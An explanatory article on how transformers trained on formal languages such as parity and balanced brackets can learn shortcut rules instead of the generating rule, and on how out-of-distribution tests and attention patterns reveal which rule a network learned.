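# Shortcut solutions in transformers trained on formal languages, and how to test whether the rule was learned

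## Formal languages, generating rules and shortcuts

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. One example is the set of all strings of correctly nested brackets. Researchers train transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, on formal languages because they already know the rule. They can then check whether a network that answers correctly follows that rule or a shortcut that gives the same answers on the test strings.

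The string `(()())` has as many opening as closing brackets, and it is correctly nested, meaning that every closing bracket pairs with an opening bracket somewhere to its left. Someone who saw only this string, labelled "correct", could not tell which of the two properties earned the label. A second example such as `()(())` would not help, because it has both properties too. The string `())(()` would separate them, because it has three brackets of each kind but its third symbol closes nothing. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a training set of a million strings that left out every string of this kind. Half of the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could reach a perfect score using either rule.

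### Languages and the machines that recognize them

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic vocabulary. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any finite or infinite set of strings. A recognizer is a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The generating rule of a language is the grammar or automaton that determines which strings belong to it or, equivalently, which symbols may come next after a given beginning.

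The simplest recognizer is the finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. It reads from left to right and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Without the accepting states, what remains is a semiautomaton, which Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write as

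q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the t-th symbol and δ is the transition function. Parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits holds an odd or even number of ones, needs only two states. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it alone, so the string 1101 takes the automaton from "even" through odd, even and even to odd.

A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would have to keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item on top. It puts each opening bracket on the stack and, at each closing bracket, takes the top item off and checks that the types match. With `[()]`, every check succeeds and the stack ends empty, so the automaton accepts. With `([)]`, the round closing bracket does not match the square opening bracket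 on top, so the automaton rejects.

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, give its grammar in one line:

X → ε | ⟨ᵢ X ⟩ᵢ X, for i = 1, …, k.

An X can be replaced by the empty string, ε, or by an opening bracket of type i, another X, the matching closing bracket and one more X. The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, which is also the size of the stack. Dyck-(k,D) contains the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D. Because of this limit, a finite automaton can recognize the language without an unbounded stack. For two types of bracket and a maximum depth of three, the stack has only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible contents, and the automaton can have a state for each. Yao and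 colleagues argue that the bounded version is also the better model of human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

With a single type of bracket the stack reduces to a counter. Write o(j) and c(j) for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. A string of length n belongs to Dyck-1 if it meets two conditions:

- o(n) = c(n), meaning that the totals are equal;
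- o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, meaning that no prefix has more closing than opening brackets.

Li and colleagues use the name Equal-Count for the rule that checks only the totals, and Nested for the rule that checks both conditions.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject |
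| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject |

Equal-Count and Nested are competing rules on the training set of Li and colleagues: they agree on every example in it and disagree elsewhere.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the whole row of vectors through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has two parts, which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) define in *The Transformer Cookbook*. Attention moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weighted average

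c_i = Σ_j α_{ij} v_j,

where v_j is a vector computed from position j and the weights α_{ij} add up to one. The size of a weight depends on how well a "query" vector from position i matches a "key" vector from position j. After that a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same parameters everywhere and no input from other positions. In many models a mask restricts attention to the current position and those before it.

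Averaging is enough for counting. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, give an opening bracket the value +1, a closing bracket the value −1, and every visible position the same weight. The average at position i is then (o(i) − c(i))/i, the depth divided by the length so far. At the fourth symbol of `(()())` it is 2/4. At the last symbol it is zero exactly when the totals are equal, so one round of attention settles Equal-Count. For Nested the network must also find out whether the value fell below zero anywhere along the way. In their construction the per-position network marks the negative values and a further layer of attention collects the marks, so the nesting rule costs more layers than the counting rule. (C-RASP, a small programming language that mirrors transformers, moves information between positions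 only by counting of this kind.)

An average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so transformers usually receive a positional encoding, a signal added to each symbol's vector that marks its position. Common choices are sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, or a separate learned vector for each position. The mask also supplies some information about order, but not always enough. In a string of identical symbols, every position averages over identical vectors, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a network with a mask but no positional encoding cannot tell whether the number of a's is even or odd. With learned vectors, if no training string reaches 60 symbols, training never adjusts the vector for position 60, and the network may fail on longer strings regardless of the rule it has learned.

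A recurrent network, the older design for sequences, updates one hidden state symbol by symbol and can copy an automaton's transitions directly. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps six for an input of thousands of symbols, so it cannot use a separate layer for each symbol.

Chance also affects what a network learns. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on examples in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices. For each configuration, Li and colleagues used five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. This repetition is necessary because results can vary between runs. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that standard training on bounded Dyck languages reached vastly different solutions even after they had severely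 constrained the architecture.

### Two training formats

In classification, the network reads a whole string and labels it correct or incorrect, usually from the vector at the last position. This matches the definition of a recognizer, but it requires incorrect strings as well as correct ones, and the choice of incorrect strings matters a lot. Fewer than one in a hundred random strings of forty brackets are balanced, and most of the unbalanced ones look so different from balanced ones that a network can reject them by superficial features. Butoi and colleagues therefore generate only half of their negative examples at random. They make the other half by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols, usually just a few, in a correct string.

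The alternative is to predict the legal next symbols. The network trains only on correct strings, and at every position it must output the set of symbols that could come next, including an end marker wherever the string could stop. After `([` in Dyck-2, the legal symbols are `(`, `[` and `]`. In parity, both bits are legal everywhere, so only the end marker's legality depends on the state. A network that performs this task perfectly can also classify strings, by accepting a string if each symbol is in the predicted set and the end marker is in the set predicted after the last symbol. Language modelling is similar, but the network learns probabilities for the next symbol from the continuations that actually occur and is never given the full legal set.

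Bhattamishra and colleagues prefer legal-symbol prediction because it is harder to pass by luck. They count a string as correct only if the predicted set is right at every position, so a constant answer scores close to zero, compared with 50% in balanced classification. They also cite earlier experiments in which LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, failed on adversarial examples when trained to classify randomly sampled Dyck-1 strings, but learned the correct mechanism when trained to predict legal symbols. Butoi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they added next-symbol prediction, language modelling or both to classification across 18 languages and three architectures. No combination was consistently better, and classification alone was best more often than any other choice.

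### Why a finite sample leaves the rule open

If the longest training string has 40 symbols, a rule that differs from the true one only on a single longer string fits every training example just as well, and there are infinitely many such rules. Butoi and colleagues use the term inductive bias for an architecture's tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another.

Most of these altered rules are absurd, and it is hard to see why a network would learn them, but a limit on depth is more plausible. Any finite set of Dyck-1 strings has a greatest depth D, and Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a language model trained on it may learn either Dyck-1 or the version that stops at D. They think legal-symbol prediction removes the problem, because its labels mark another opening bracket as legal at depth D. Those labels rule out a limit at D, but not a limit at D + 1. The rule with the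 higher limit gives the same labels as Dyck-1 on every training string, because no training string reaches depth D + 1, where the rule would first forbid an opening bracket.

More data helps distinguish the competing rules only if it includes strings on which they disagree. Among strings of length 20, 184,756 have ten brackets of each kind, and just 16,796 of these are nested. The remaining 167,960 satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested. They make up about one in six of all strings of that length, so a uniformly random sample would contain plenty of them, and Li and colleagues had to exclude them deliberately.

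### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it reproduces the states of a semiautomaton on inputs of length T with far fewer than T layers. Such a network computes in parallel what the semiautomaton computes one symbol at a time, and it need not make any mistakes. In other research on neural networks, a shortcut usually means a solution that relies on an accidental regularity in the training data and fails when that regularity is absent.

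Here, a *parallel solution* is a computation with far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols, and it may be exactly correct. A *shortcut* is a solution that gives right answers on the training distribution but departs from the generating rule on other inputs. A solution can be both. For example, a network might solve parity by adding up all the ones at once and then looking up whether the total is odd. This is exact if the lookup works for every total, but if training covered only some totals, the lookup may be wrong on the others. Liu and colleagues also point out that a computational shortcut can be a statistical one when a network has only partly learned it.

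Whether a solution counts as a shortcut also depends on which rule we assume generated the data. The training labels fit Nested and Equal-Count equally well, but Li and colleagues score their networks against Nested, so a network that follows Equal-Count is marked wrong on every excluded string.

### Length tests and depth tests

An in-distribution test uses new strings from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses strings from a different source. The most common out-of-distribution test measures length generalization, the ability to stay correct on strings longer than any in training. Butoi and colleagues train on strings of up to 40 symbols and test on strings of up to 500. Bhattamishra and colleagues mostly train on strings of up to 50 symbols and report separate scores for longer ranges, such as 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. Depth generalization is the ability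 to stay correct on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Length and depth can vary almost independently. The string `()()()…` can run to any length at depth one, while a string of depth D needs only 2D symbols. A length test on Dyck-(k,D) therefore doesn't show what the network would do at depth D + 1. Neither a length test nor a depth test is guaranteed to distinguish competing rules. A network that follows Equal-Count would pass a length test of any size if all the long strings obeyed both rules or neither. Li and colleagues test which rule a network learned by using a thousand strings of ordinary length that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same design, in which networks that learned Nested reject the excluded strings and networks that learned Equal-Count accept them.

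The difference matters most to people who hope to learn from a model by reading out what it knows. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) describes "microscope AI", a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a model to predict data, inspect its insides, and use what they find to guide their own decisions, instead of building systems that act in the world. Olah's example is an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, as opposed to its translations. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger notes that the plan depends on predictive models having "useful internal representations". Extraction, which turns a model into an explicit program, automaton or grammar, can recover the rule only if the model has learned it. If a network had learned Equal-Count, a flawless extraction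 would describe the network accurately but would be wrong about nested brackets. With a synthetic language, researchers can catch that error because they wrote the rule themselves.

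## Parity: counting the ones instead of tracking the state

A network can compute parity by tracking the automaton's state or by counting the ones and looking up the total. On the string 1101 the two procedures run like this:

| Symbol read | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, flipped at each 1 | odd | even | even | odd |
| Number of ones so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Table entry for that number | odd | even | even | odd |

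State tracking requires learning four facts, namely what a 0 and a 1 each do to "even" and to "odd". A handful of training strings contains all four, and they apply at every position, however long the string. Counting requires learning whether each possible total is even or odd, which makes 101 entries for strings of 100 bits. A network that memorizes these entries one at a time learns nothing about 90 from 48, 49 and 50. But a transformer can easily compute the total, because attention averages over all positions in one step.

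### Shallow solutions exist for every finite automaton

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for a parallel solution, which they define formally as a sequence of networks, one for each input length T, with depth o(T). This means that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. Each network must be exact at its own length but may fail on longer strings. Liu and colleagues also require the width to grow no faster than a polynomial in T, because a wide enough network could memorize all 2^T bit strings.

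"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" first proves that every semiautomaton has a solution of depth O(log T), where T is the length of the input. The construction treats each symbol as a function on states and combines neighbouring functions in pairs. In parity, 0 means "keep" and 1 means "flip", so two flips combine into a keep. With eight symbols, the first round of combining leaves four functions, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one function for the whole string. A string of 100 symbols takes seven rounds.

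For many semiautomata, the depth need not grow with the input length T. Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows how to break semiautomata into simple components, much as whole numbers factor into primes. A large class, the "solvable" semiautomata, needs only counters that count modulo some number and memory cells that hold a value until a later symbol overwrites it. One transformer layer can simulate either component, and the total number of layers depends on the number of states, not on T. The smallest non-solvable case has 60 states. Liu and colleagues prove that no constant-depth transformer with polynomial width and logarithmic precision can simulate a non-solvable case on long inputs unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which they conjecture is false.

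Parity is about the simplest solvable case, a single counter modulo 2. One layer is enough. Attention computes the sum, and the feed-forward network reduces it to odd or even. This reduction is the only part of the general construction that must grow with the sequence length T, because an ordinary feed-forward network needs more units to handle more possible totals. Units with a periodic response, such as a sine, would remove this need, but standard transformers do not have them.

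These theorems prove that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, including counters modulo 2 to 8, bounded brackets, walks along a line between two walls, and several groups of permutations. The networks saw fresh random strings of 100 symbols, with the correct state as the target after every symbol. Memorizing strings could not have helped, because there are more than 10³⁰ of them and training used a few million at most. For every semiautomaton, networks of at least one depth exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings. Accuracy on parity reached 99.8% with two layers, while the permutations of five objects needed 13 layers to pass 99%.

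Those figures come from the best of 20 runs, and they measure accuracy per position, so a string of 100 positions with one error still scores 99%. With four layers, the best parity run scored 100% and the median run 80.9%. Training can therefore find a shallow solution to parity, but it often fails to.

### Changing the number of ones

In a string of 100 fair bits, the number of ones has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A string with 90 ones is eight standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about one in 10¹⁷. Strings with 75 or more ones should occur less than once in a million. A network that learned parity by counting would therefore have had almost no examples for the top quarter of its count-to-parity table.

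Liu and colleagues tested this on networks trained with 40-bit strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. They kept the test strings the same length but varied the probability of a 1 from 5% to 95%. At 90%, a typical string has 36 ones, and five million training strings would be expected to include fewer than one with that many. The transformers' accuracy, averaged over 25 networks, fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half. LSTMs stayed perfect throughout, as expected, since a string with 36 ones involves only transitions that a recurrent network was already trained on.

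A second test sorted the strings by their number of ones, and the networks made more errors at low totals than at high ones. A simple table of totals would predict the opposite, because low totals were more common in training. Training supplied a label at every position, and every string began with prefixes that contained few ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had tied each total to the positions where it usually occurs. Five ones among the first 10 bits turn up in a quarter of all strings, but five ones among 40 bits turn up about once in 1.7 million. That can't be the whole explanation, since 35 ones among 40 bits are exactly as rare. But when Liu and colleagues shifted the position numbers at random during training, accuracy at low totals improved significantly, which supports the idea that position was involved.

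Longer strings combine both difficulties. After training at length 40, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on lengths up to 128, while the LSTMs again made no errors. Randomly shifting positions by up to 400 places exposed the transformers to every position number used in the test. This helped but did not close the gap, and removing the positional encoding had a similar effect. A string of 128 fair bits has 64 ones on average, more than any 40-bit string can have, so a network that counts ones would not have learned whether that count is odd or even, even if it handled every position correctly.

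In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the number of ones while keeping the length fixed. They fine-tuned LaMDA, a family of Google language models, on 30-bit strings containing 10 to 20 ones, then tested the models on 30-bit strings with 1 to 30 ones. The test therefore included new totals but no new positions. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range. Outside it, accuracy was no better than guessing overall and alternated between 0% and nearly 100% from one total to the next. This happened because the models gave one fixed answer when ones clearly predominated and the other when zeros did, and a fixed answer is correct for every second total.

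Anil and colleagues conclude that the models count the ones and then apply thresholds to the count. Their evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't establish the exact mechanism. But it is hard to reconcile with state tracking, because a model that flipped a bit at each 1 should still work at the twenty-first.

Model size made little difference in a companion experiment with strings of 10 to 21 bits, where models from 244 million to 64 billion parameters failed on longer strings in the same way. Changing the learning rate and batch size greatly affected accuracy at new lengths but left the in-distribution loss about the same. In-distribution scores therefore could not be used to identify the networks that generalized better.

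### Why training rarely reaches an exact solution

Transformers can compute parity, so the obstacle lies elsewhere. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every input length, using ordinary softmax attention and a positional encoding that does not depend on the length. They also prove that one layer cannot do this. Their proof is compatible with the one-layer solution of Liu and colleagues because it applies to networks of fixed size, while the feed-forward network in that solution grows with the input.

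Their proof relies on sensitivity, the number of positions in a string at which flipping the bit would change the answer. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so 1101 has sensitivity 4 and any string of n bits has sensitivity n. The majority function, which checks whether more than half the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of only about √n, because on most strings flipping one bit does not change the majority. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer cannot grow faster than √n times a power of log n, which is slower than the growth of n that parity requires.

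In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why transformers have trouble learning parity even when a solution exists. If attention is uniform over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only 1/n but must change the output from "even" to "odd". The network has to amplify that small difference, either with large weights or through layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a common size and so magnifies small ones. Hahn and Rofin prove that the combination of weight size and magnification required for parity grows without limit as strings get longer.

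A network that depends on so much amplification is fragile. Let T_θ(x) be the output, +1 or −1, of a network with parameters θ on string x, and let Δ be a random change of size ρ to those parameters. Hahn and Rofin measure the sharpness of a solution as

L_{ρ,n} = E_x E_{‖Δ‖=ρ} (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²,

the average squared change in the output over strings of length n. Their main theorem considers very long strings first and then lets ρ shrink to zero. In that limit, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that becomes negligible when the vectors are wide. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. However small the change to the parameters, there is a length beyond which it ruins the solution. For majority, √n/n tends to zero and the theorem implies no such fragility.

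Training has to find parameter settings that the loss at nearby settings does not point toward. The argument also applies to length generalization, because a network that is slightly off the exact solution may work at length 30 and fail at length 300. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on single lengths from 4 to 30 and found that the sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length. Solutions for three less sensitive functions, including majority, stayed orders of magnitude less sharp. During training at length 25, the loss fell suddenly at the same time as sharpness jumped.

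They are open about the limits of the theorem. It concerns very long inputs, a single output and transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the set of solutions without tracing how training moves among them. Still, related results point the same way:

- *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained networks on a version of parity that accepts only even totals up to a limit set by a number k. Two comparison tasks, counting and majority, were fitted almost perfectly, but parity fell short of 100% on its own training range from k = 16 upwards, with 93.4% at k = 32.
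- *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the sharpness to the lookup itself, since a feed-forward network that alternates between odd and even must approximate a rapidly oscillating function.
- *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that C-RASP cannot express parity. Its programs compare counts, and on long enough strings of identical symbols every comparison settles on one result, whereas parity has to keep alternating.

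Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, also attribute the difficulty to optimization, because their transformers failed to fit even the training data.

### Labels at every position

The parity networks of Liu and colleagues fit their training distribution at length 100, at least in the best runs. One likely reason is that they received the correct state after every symbol during training. A single label for a 100-bit string gives almost no signal about partial progress. A network that correctly computes the parity of the first 99 bits but ignores the last would be right on exactly half of all 100-bit strings, which is no better than guessing. With a label at every position, the same network would be right at 99 positions out of 100. The first labels are also easy to learn, because the parity of a two-bit prefix has sensitivity 2, and each further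 position adds only one bit.

In the hidden parity problem, the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, and the learner has to work out which bits matter. The parity of any wrong subset matches the correct answer on half of all strings, so methods that learn from average errors, such as gradient descent, get very little signal. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can still learn the task if training first supplies the intermediate steps and then removes them, starting from the left, until the network gives the answer directly. The proof assumes feed-forward units that already output 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, so the network doesn't have to learn to tell odd from even.

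When Liu and colleagues labeled each state only with some probability, the transformers' accuracy on parity held up as the labels became sparser, though it fell significantly on permutations of five objects. Sparse random labels still cover short prefixes, which are easy cases. If each position had a 1% chance of being labeled, 600,000 strings would include about 6,000 labels for the second position. Training sets that label only the end of long strings have no such easy cases.

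However, labeling every intermediate state did not stop the networks from counting. The networks that broke down when the share of ones changed had been trained with these labels. The labels specify the correct answer after each symbol, but a network can still compute each answer by recounting the ones in the whole prefix.

### Writing the state down

A more direct remedy is a scratchpad, where the network writes intermediate results into the text and reads them back. For parity, it writes the state after each bit, so the next step requires only the current bit and the last written state. Hahn and Rofin point out that this bounds the sensitivity of each step, regardless of the string's length. In their experiments, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to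 solve parity this way if the model is given the correct earlier steps during training.

A scratchpad makes state tracking possible but does not guarantee it, because the network can still count the ones without using the recorded states. Liu and colleagues found that a scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings. They then added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions, such as those holding the current bit and the latest state. With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual shares of ones. The scratchpad makes the network slower, since it must take one step for each symbol in the string.

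Anil and colleagues had similar trouble with scratchpads in fine-tuned language models. On inputs longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few written steps, though they had performed the same kind of step correctly on short inputs. Attention probably failed to pick out the right bit among so many others. Large models did better when worked examples in the prompt demonstrated the method. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) improves training with a conjecture about which short programs transformers learn easily, and reports the first strong length generalization on parity by transformers trained from scratch.

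### Looping the layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the input without the model writing out intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) matched the number of loops to the number of steps a problem requires, supervised only the final answer, and obtained better length generalization than its baselines. The natural interpretation is that each loop carries out one step of the automaton.

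*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that reading. Wu and colleagues trained three looped networks on parity with strings of 1 to 20 bits, using n loops for n bits and a label only at the end. On lengths from 101 to 500, accuracy was between 35% and 45%. In one network, the correct answer appeared earlier by almost one loop per 100 bits, so by length 400 the output was read nearly four loops too late. A small trained correction raised that network's accuracy from 45% to 74% on this range, but beyond length 500 the corrected version did worse than the original. These networks received the input only at the first loop, whereas the 2024 design adds it again at every loop, so the result does not overturn the earlier one. It does show that repeating the same weights doesn't guarantee one step per loop. In a related task, following a path through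 a graph, Wu and colleagues found that a single network advanced one node per loop on some inputs and two on others.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proposes distinguishing such mechanisms by measuring how the number of loops before the answer settles grows with input length. The number may stay flat, grow logarithmically or grow linearly, as one would expect from a constant-depth solution, pairwise combination and step-by-step tracking, respectively. Which of these a network learns depends on the pressure that training applies, not on recurrence itself.

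*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains loop k of a model to output the state after k operations, and rescales the internal vectors after every loop to keep their size from drifting. The main test tracks five objects through a series of swaps, a harder problem than parity, which can serve as a partial step. After training on at most 32 moves, a small language model tracked all five objects correctly in 95.5% of 512-move sequences, averaged over six runs, compared with 0.8% for the same model fine-tuned to write out every state. In a related permutation task, the full method worked on sequences at least sixteen times the training length. Without the rescaling, accuracy broke down at about twice the training length, and with labels for the final answer only, the best run lasted to eight times the training length.

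Intermediate labels are rarely available outside synthetic tasks, but Wang and colleagues found a partial substitute. The first k operations of a long problem form a short problem, and the model learns short problems early. Its answer to the short problem can therefore serve as the target for loop k of the long one. With this method, the model needed only final-answer labels and reached 85% at sixteen times the training length.

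A correct answer on a long input does not prove that a looped network passed through every state. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied tasks in which a later operation can erase differences between earlier states, as multiplying by ten modulo 50 does. Some of their networks generalized to longer inputs although most of the early states could not be read from their internal vectors. This shortcut does not work for parity, because "keep" and "flip" are both reversible, so differences between states never disappear.

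Failure on a long input is just as ambiguous. Liang and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to 12 symbols. One of them learned a reusable step, yet it carried out only 5.5% of the later steps correctly on inputs of length 30. When the researchers replaced the vector that held its current state with the corresponding vector from a run on the first 20 symbols of the same input, and changed nothing else, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The network could still apply the transition rule, but on the longer input its stored state had become too degraded to use.

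## Balanced brackets: counting versus nesting

A network can count brackets perfectly and still give the wrong answer, whereas in parity a network that counts the ones is right as long as its table of totals is right. Li and colleagues trained 270 networks on strings that fit Equal-Count and Nested equally well, then checked which rule each network applied to strings left out of training.

### The networks and their training

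The million training examples consisted of 200,000 distinct strings, which each network saw five times. The strings had even lengths from 2 to 40 symbols. For the incorrect half, Li and colleagues chose every bracket at random and discarded any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. For the correct half, they drew uniformly from all nested strings of the chosen length.

The networks were small, with 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. They had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Heads are attention steps that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own queries and keys. The researchers also set weight decay to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every training step, so parts of the network that don't help reduce the error tend to shrink towards zero. The researchers trained each of the 18 resulting configurations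 with 15 combinations of random seeds, for a total of 270 networks.

Each network read a string from left to right and classified it at an end marker. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Accuracy on this test is the share of strings a network rejects, so a pure nesting rule scores 100% and a pure counting rule scores 0%.

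### Three rules on the excluded strings

Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their outputs on the test strings and found three clusters. One followed Equal-Count, and 66 networks accepted every test string. Another approximated Nested, with accuracies of around 90%. Networks in the third cluster had an accuracy of about 55% and gave almost identical outputs. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one, a rule that Li and colleagues call First-Symbol.

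| String | Depth after each symbol | Equal-Count | First-Symbol | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | accept |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | reject | accept | reject |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accept | reject | reject |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | accept | reject |

The strings `(())` and `(()(` could both occur in training, while `))((` and `())(` could occur only in the test. Only Equal-Count accepts `))((`. Both Equal-Count and First-Symbol accept `())(`, but Nested rejects it because the third symbol has no open bracket to close.

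An accuracy of 55% follows from the First-Symbol rule, although it looks like guessing. Half of all strings with equal totals begin with a closing bracket, and none of those are nested. The test leaves out the nested strings, which all begin with an opening bracket, so the share that begins with a closing bracket rises to 1/2 + 1/n for strings of length n, which is exactly 55% at length 20.

Many of the networks followed no simple rule on the test strings, although Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the view that networks either follow a rule or do not, with little in between. Only three networks rejected all 1,000 test strings. About 53% of the networks settled at an accuracy of at most 20% or at least 80%, and the First-Symbol cluster accounts for another 7%. The remaining 40%, roughly, ended in between or were still changing late in training.

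### A heuristic that shows only on unfamiliar strings

The 18 First-Symbol networks cannot have relied on that rule alone during training. Every nested string begins with an opening bracket, but so do half of the random incorrect strings. The rule alone would therefore classify only 75% of the training distribution correctly, but these networks classified at least 99% correctly.

Li and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training and remained after a better solution replaced it. They suggest that the network learned to suppress this circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with that configuration. With weight decay, one-layer networks always ended up with Equal-Count. Many of the one-layer networks that finished with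 Equal-Count had also passed through a stage with about 55% accuracy. At the saved checkpoints from this stage, their judgments almost always depended on the first symbol. Accuracy alone would not have identified this heuristic, because deeper networks passed through the same range without following it.

The behaviour also fits a simpler description. Suppose a network accepts a string if its totals are equal *and* it begins with an opening bracket. This rule is right on every training string. On the test strings the totals are always equal, so only the first-symbol check affects the answer, and the network behaves exactly like First-Symbol. Such a network would have nothing to suppress during training. Li and colleagues inferred the circuit from behaviour, and both accounts predict the same behaviour on the test strings. In both, a network that can count does not need the first-symbol check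 to fit the training data, which would explain why weight decay removes it.

### Depth, weight decay and chance

No one-layer network learned Nested. This fits the construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues, which needs an extra layer for nesting. Two-layer networks mostly leaned toward nesting, and only 2% rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings. Three-layer networks varied most, with 20 of the 90 rejecting fewer than a tenth of the test strings and 13 rejecting at least nine tenths. An extra layer does not make nesting harder to express, so the limits of the architecture cannot explain why so many three-layer networks learned to count. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

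Weight decay made networks of the same kind more alike. It pushed two-layer networks toward Nested, and one-layer and three-layer networks toward Equal-Count. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, these results suggest that which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth.

Li and colleagues also found that random variation in only the initial weights or only the order of the training data could shift out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, while accuracy on familiar strings stayed the same. Networks that learned Equal-Count usually settled on it early. Those that learned Nested often did so long after they had reached 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so stopping training when the validation score levels off could change which rule a network learns. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same data, and every one rejected more than 60% of the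 test strings.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues wanted to predict a network's behaviour on the excluded strings by looking only at how it processed familiar ones. They examined the attention weights from the end marker, where the network gives its verdict, to each bracket. Let a(j) be the weight on symbol j and d(j) = o(j) − c(j) the depth at that point. A position with d(j) < 0 is a violation, because more brackets have closed than opened. A head favours violations on a given string if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

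a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) < 0,

and it favours non-violations if a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) ≥ 0. A *hierarchical head* does one or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

Almost all hierarchical heads were one of two types. A *violation-detecting head* consistently favours violations. A *sign-matching head* favours violations if the last symbol is a violation, and non-violations if it is not.

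| String | Depth after each symbol | Positions favoured by a violation-detecting head | Positions favoured by a sign-matching head |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (possible in training) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `())(((` (possible in training) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| `())(` (test only) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The prediction rule was that a network with at least one head that was hierarchical on familiar strings should follow Nested. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the rule missed the other 32%. Those networks may have checked the nesting with nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues proved can be enough.

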